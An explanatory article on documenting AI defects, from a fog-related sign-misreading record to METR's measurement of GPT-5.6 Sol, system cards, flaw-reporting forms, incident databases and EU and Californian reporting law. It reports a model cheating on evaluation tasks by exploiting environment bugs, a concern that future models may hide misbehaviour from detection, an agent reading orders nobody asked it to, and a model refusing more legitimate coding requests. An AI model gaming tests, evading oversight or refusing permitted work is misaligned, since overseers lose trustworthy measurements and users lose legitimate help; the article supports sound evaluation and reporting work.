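The carmaker has found that fog makes its classifier misread temporary signs with yellow backgrounds. The tester who noticed this may have left the company by the time a developer retrains the model. A defect record lets people who didn't see the failure reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check whether a repair worked.

### A complete record

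Most readers use only part of a record. A developer needs the exact version and input. A manager deciding whether to delay a release looks at the severity and the failure rate, and the next tester needs the status and the last retest. If a car later crashes, an investigator will want to know what the company knew and when. This invented record would serve all of them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
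| Number and title | RS-147: yellow temporary signs misread in fog |
| Opened | 4 May 2026, fog-test team |
| Version | Classifier 4.2 (checksum of the weights on file); car software 11.3 |
| Settings | Images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels; no randomness |
| Exact input | Photograph 0612 with fog program 2.1, visibility 150 m, random seed 77; clear and foggy files attached |
| Expected output | "Lane closed". Two reviewers read the foggy sign this way without seeing the label or the output |
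| Observed output | "Road narrows", confidence 0.91. Clear photograph: "Lane closed", confidence 0.97 |
| Runs and failures | This photograph: 5 failures in 5 runs. Original test: new errors in fog on 14 of 40 yellow signs and 44 of 940 others. New photographs: 62 of 200 yellow signs (31%; 95% interval 25% to 37%) |
| Conditions | Daylight, artificial fog, visibility 100 to 200 m. Not tested: night, rain, real fog |
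| Suspected cause | Only 12 of the 48,000 training photographs show yellow signs in fog |
| Severity | High: the car could stay in a closed lane and brake late near people working on the road |
| Interim measure | In fog, the car hands control to the driver when it detects a yellow sign |
| Retest | 15 June 2026, another 200 yellow signs. New errors in fog: version 4.2, 60; retrained with 500 foggy yellow signs, 14; retrained with 500 foggy signs of other colours, 52 |
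| Status | Open. The repaired version's error rate is 7% (3.5% to 10.5%), and the pass mark is under 10%. Next test: 600 new signs |

The checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It protects against a common mix-up in which two people both test "version 4.2" but one has an older copy. The random seed lets a developer produce the same fog again, and the attached files are a backup in case the fog program changes.

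A defect report gives the source of the expected output, because a reader who doubts the verdict needs to know who decided that a sign reads "Lane closed". It also gives the number of runs alongside the number of failures, because 14 misread signs mean little unless the reader knows the tester tried 40.

The conditions include what nobody has tested. Without that line, a reader could easily assume that the classifier handles yellow signs well at night.

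The suspected cause has its own field because it is an opinion that may change, while the observed output should never change. In this record, the retest supports the suspected cause because foggy yellow signs in the training data helped far more than foggy signs of other colours. The record stays open because the top of the interval is above the pass mark. If the true rate is 7%, a test with 600 signs should be enough to decide whether to close it.

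An assistant's record needs more detail. The exact input includes the customer's last question, the shop's standing instructions, the earlier messages and anything the tools returned. The tester should also record the temperature, the time and how the request reached the model. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper about a reporting system for outside testers, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why with the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A developer needs these details to find the problem, but most of the reporting forms they examined ask only for the model's name. A customer who rents a model may also be unable to see when the supplier changes it, so the tester should save the complete replies while they are available.

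Severity can be hard to judge from a single case. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery or slightly misleading answers can look minor for one user but become serious across millions. The system therefore includes separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

### Behaviour that no test anticipated

Suppose the shoe shop's agent correctly refuses a late return, but looks through the customer's five previous orders before it replies. The test passes because the test oracle checks only the refund. No rule forbids looking through old orders, so the behaviour is an anomaly rather than a failure. A tester who records only passes and failures will have no record of it.

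CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft European standard, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), similarly defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a requirement, and a requirement as something both stated and obligatory. By that definition, the agent's search is not a nonconformity unless the shop or a privacy law has already forbidden it. A company that records only nonconformities will therefore miss behaviour that nobody thought to regulate.

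An observation record can use most of the same fields, with a few changes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Opened five past orders, then refused the return correctly |
| Expected behaviour | None stated |
| How the tester noticed | Read the tool log while checking a different failure |
| How often | 46 of 2,000 earlier test conversations about returns (2.3%), found by searching the logs |
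| Possible explanations | Looking for the purchase date; copying a pattern from its instructions; unknown |
| Possible harm | Private data in the conversation; slower replies |
| Decision needed | Should the agent read past orders? Shop manager to decide by 1 July |

The entry for what happened describes actions, not motives. Another person can check "opened five past orders" in the log, whereas "snooped on the customer" implies a purpose and could lead a developer to look for the wrong cause. The entry for how often it happened also has to include how much the tester checked, because one strange event in ten logs means something very different from one in 2,000.

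The manager may decide that the behaviour is harmless and close the record. If she forbids it, the shop gains a new requirement, and the tester can write a test for it. The earlier conversations passed under the old rules, so the shop should keep those scores and add new ones beside them. Otherwise, the agent will appear to have become worse on the day the rule changed.

### How to count runs that break the rules

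METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced a similar decision in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

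In some runs, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. METR calls this cheating, and it detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it published the results of two other treatments as well:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
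|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks as instructed, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they discard those runs, and 70% if they count cheating as success. METR's estimates differ far more, by a factor of about 24, partly because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

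Counting cheating as failure is the best way to measure how often the model does the job it was given. But it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs where the model cheated assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting those runs as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score, which is rarely what a buyer wants to know.

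METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It is better to record each run as "solved", "failed" or "broke the rules", so that readers can recount the results if they would treat rule-breaking differently. Recording only "pass" or "fail" makes the tester's choice permanent.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Testers should always state in their report who had the power to stop or change it.

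### Model cards and system cards

Defect records are mostly internal documents. Customers usually see a summary instead, and Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a format for one. A model card is a one- or two-page document published with a trained model. It covers:

- who made the model, when, and which version it is
- what it is for, and which uses are out of scope
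- the factors that may affect performance, including groups of people, equipment and environments
- the metrics, the test data and, where possible, the training data
- results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations

The version entry lets readers match known bugs to the right model. The carmaker's card should give a separate error rate for yellow signs in fog and list night driving as untested. Mitchell and colleagues complained that machine learning then had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them. Their format became popular, but *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) still describes documentation in practice as falling short in effort and quality.

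The large AI companies now publish much longer system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards. In one of Anthropic's, the findings on reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) begin on page 99. The same card has separate results on adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and web browsing, and it includes reports from people who tried the model before its release.

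These cards are most valuable for listing regressions as well as improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test in the card. In long conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better, but surveillance and influence operations worse. As an agent without its usual additional safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but refused more legitimate ones too. A customer who saw only the averages might not learn about either change.

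Some findings in system cards have no pass mark. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards at length, quotes one such finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. When teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, it cited only loosely relevant literature and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic calls these "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic says may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model. Distinguishing model faults from product faults is useful to a developer, and a single score would not show the difference.

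Long cards are hard to read, though. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he skips many entries that look exactly as expected but have to be there in case something goes wrong. Cards also contain mistakes. The change log in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a correction concerning material that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing the correction is good practice because readers may already have quoted the old version.

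OpenAI went further on 16 September 2026 with a voluntary scheme for reporting model behaviour it did not intend. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Regular reports can cover problems that appear after a model's card is finished. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the six reports are weak evidence of how many there were.

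### Reports from outside testers

Customers and independent researchers find defects too, and they often don't know whom to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 46 took steps to explain how to report AI vulnerabilities. The most common approach was to leave an existing security policy unchanged, while others explicitly excluded AI flaws or published no policy.

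Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that extends a proposal Longpre and others made in 2025. It accepts reports of any flaw, which they define broadly as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The behaviour of the shop's order-reading agent might qualify even though no written rule covers it.

They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little agreement:

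| Feature | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Fields on the form | From 7 (one of OpenAI's forms) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems) |
| Anonymous reports | 3 of 12 systems |
| A route to public disclosure | 9 of 12 |
| Coordination with other organizations | 8 of 12 |

Consultation with 49 experts on FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws, showed that people who find flaws want a short form, while people who receive reports want enough detail to act. The form requires six entries, such as the system, a description and the likely impact, and offers up to 30. Reporters indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, then see only the relevant questions. They can download the completed report or send it to several developers and databases at once.

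Sending a defect report to several developers matters because different models often share a flaw. At present, the person who finds a shared flaw has to notify each developer separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that would pass reports on by subject, so that a company could subscribe to every report about its model.

Some evidence is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. FLARE-AI stops these reports at the start and directs the person to the proper authorities. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave such guidance. Longpre and colleagues have user feedback on early versions of FLARE-AI but haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

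### Public databases and what they miss

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system has caused harm, and some also include near misses. The main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's incident monitor. Recorded incidents number in the thousands. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 incidents, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on the three repositories for 1,331 cases involving children. These are research samples, and a total for the field would depend on how one counts incidents.

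*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is no settled way to count AI incidents. The AIID accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same dangerous advice, a database could reasonably record one incident or 10,000.

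Most incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass to get there. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. Losses multiply across the filters, so if 90% of one kind of incident passes each filter, 53% ends up in the database. If 70% of another kind passes each one, 12% does. The first kind would look more than four times as common, even if both happened equally often.

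Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* predicts that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, will be under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that media coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. A small firm may therefore have no recorded incidents because it is careful or lucky, or because it gets little media coverage.

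Automated monitors don't report every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find no widely used system for reporting near misses, although other high-risk fields routinely collect such reports.

Vulnerability databases list weaknesses that somebody could exploit, whether or not harm has occurred. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers security, ethics and performance. The older CVE list gives each software vulnerability a standard reference number. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. They presumably mean weaknesses in models themselves, because the list has many entries for machine-learning software. A weakness in a model is harder to list than one in software, because an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a company can change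 a hosted model without giving it a new version number.

Testers can't calculate a failure rate from any of these databases, because the databases leave out the uses that went well. The databases are most useful before a test, when a tester for the shoe shop could search them for problems with other shops' assistants and add those to the specification.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this good practice a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, and under Annex IV this must include test logs and dated, signed test reports. Article 18 requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the postponed timetable for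 high-risk systems, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028. They would apply to a system that ranks job applicants, but most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

CEN and CENELEC's draft logging standard, which went out for public comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, gives more detail. The logs must let an authority or the provider check that the system was working as the approved version should and within its intended purpose. An event worth logging can also be something that should have happened but didn't, such as a warning that never appeared. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace it to its source, which could take much longer than six months.

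Article 73 of the Act covers serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list the kinds of harm and the deadlines for reporting them to the authorities:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Early reports can be incomplete. Under the European Commission's draft template, providers first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definite cause in a final report. A provider with good defect records can supply the initial information quickly. For general-purpose models, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice under which companies would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, as far as they can reconstruct them.

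The Act's definition requires harm, so a near miss doesn't count. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody has been harmed. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. No law of this kind would make the shoe shop report its agent's focus on old orders, or the carmaker report a sign that its system misread only in a test.

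### How much to publish

The case for publishing is strongest when other people can act on the information. A driver who knows about the yellow signs can take over in fog, and another carmaker can check its own classifier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold a developer to account if the records stay inside the company. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosing flaws in ordinary software greatly speeds up companies' repairs.

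The exact input in a good defect record helps an attacker as much as it helps a developer trying to reproduce the failure. Longpre and colleagues recognize that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. Logs can also expose customers, who can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

Both researchers and companies face legal risks. A researcher who probes a company's model may break its terms of use, so *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Companies worry that a written record proves they knew about a defect, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague records or none. But without records, a company can't show that it investigated promptly, and its engineers are likely to find the same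 defect twice.

In most cases, the company can immediately publish the affected versions, the conditions, the severity and any interim measure, and withhold the exact input until a repair is available. This delay is needed when someone could use the input to cause a failure, as with a sticker that makes the classifier ignore stop signs. The fog defect can be published in full immediately, because nobody can produce fog by knowing about it. Delay works less well for models that people have already downloaded, because a repair won't reach every copy. The company should set a date for publishing the input, so that it isn't withheld indefinitely if no repair arrives.

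Under-reporting is harder to solve, because honest companies can end up looking worse. A developer that searches its logs and publishes 20 problems will seem less reliable than one that checks nothing and publishes none. Mandatory reporting reduces the advantage of not looking only for the incidents it covers. METR took a more generous view of GPT-5.6 Sol, finding the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one way because OpenAI had detected and shared it. METR says it could become more worried if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, because that model may have learned to avoid detection.
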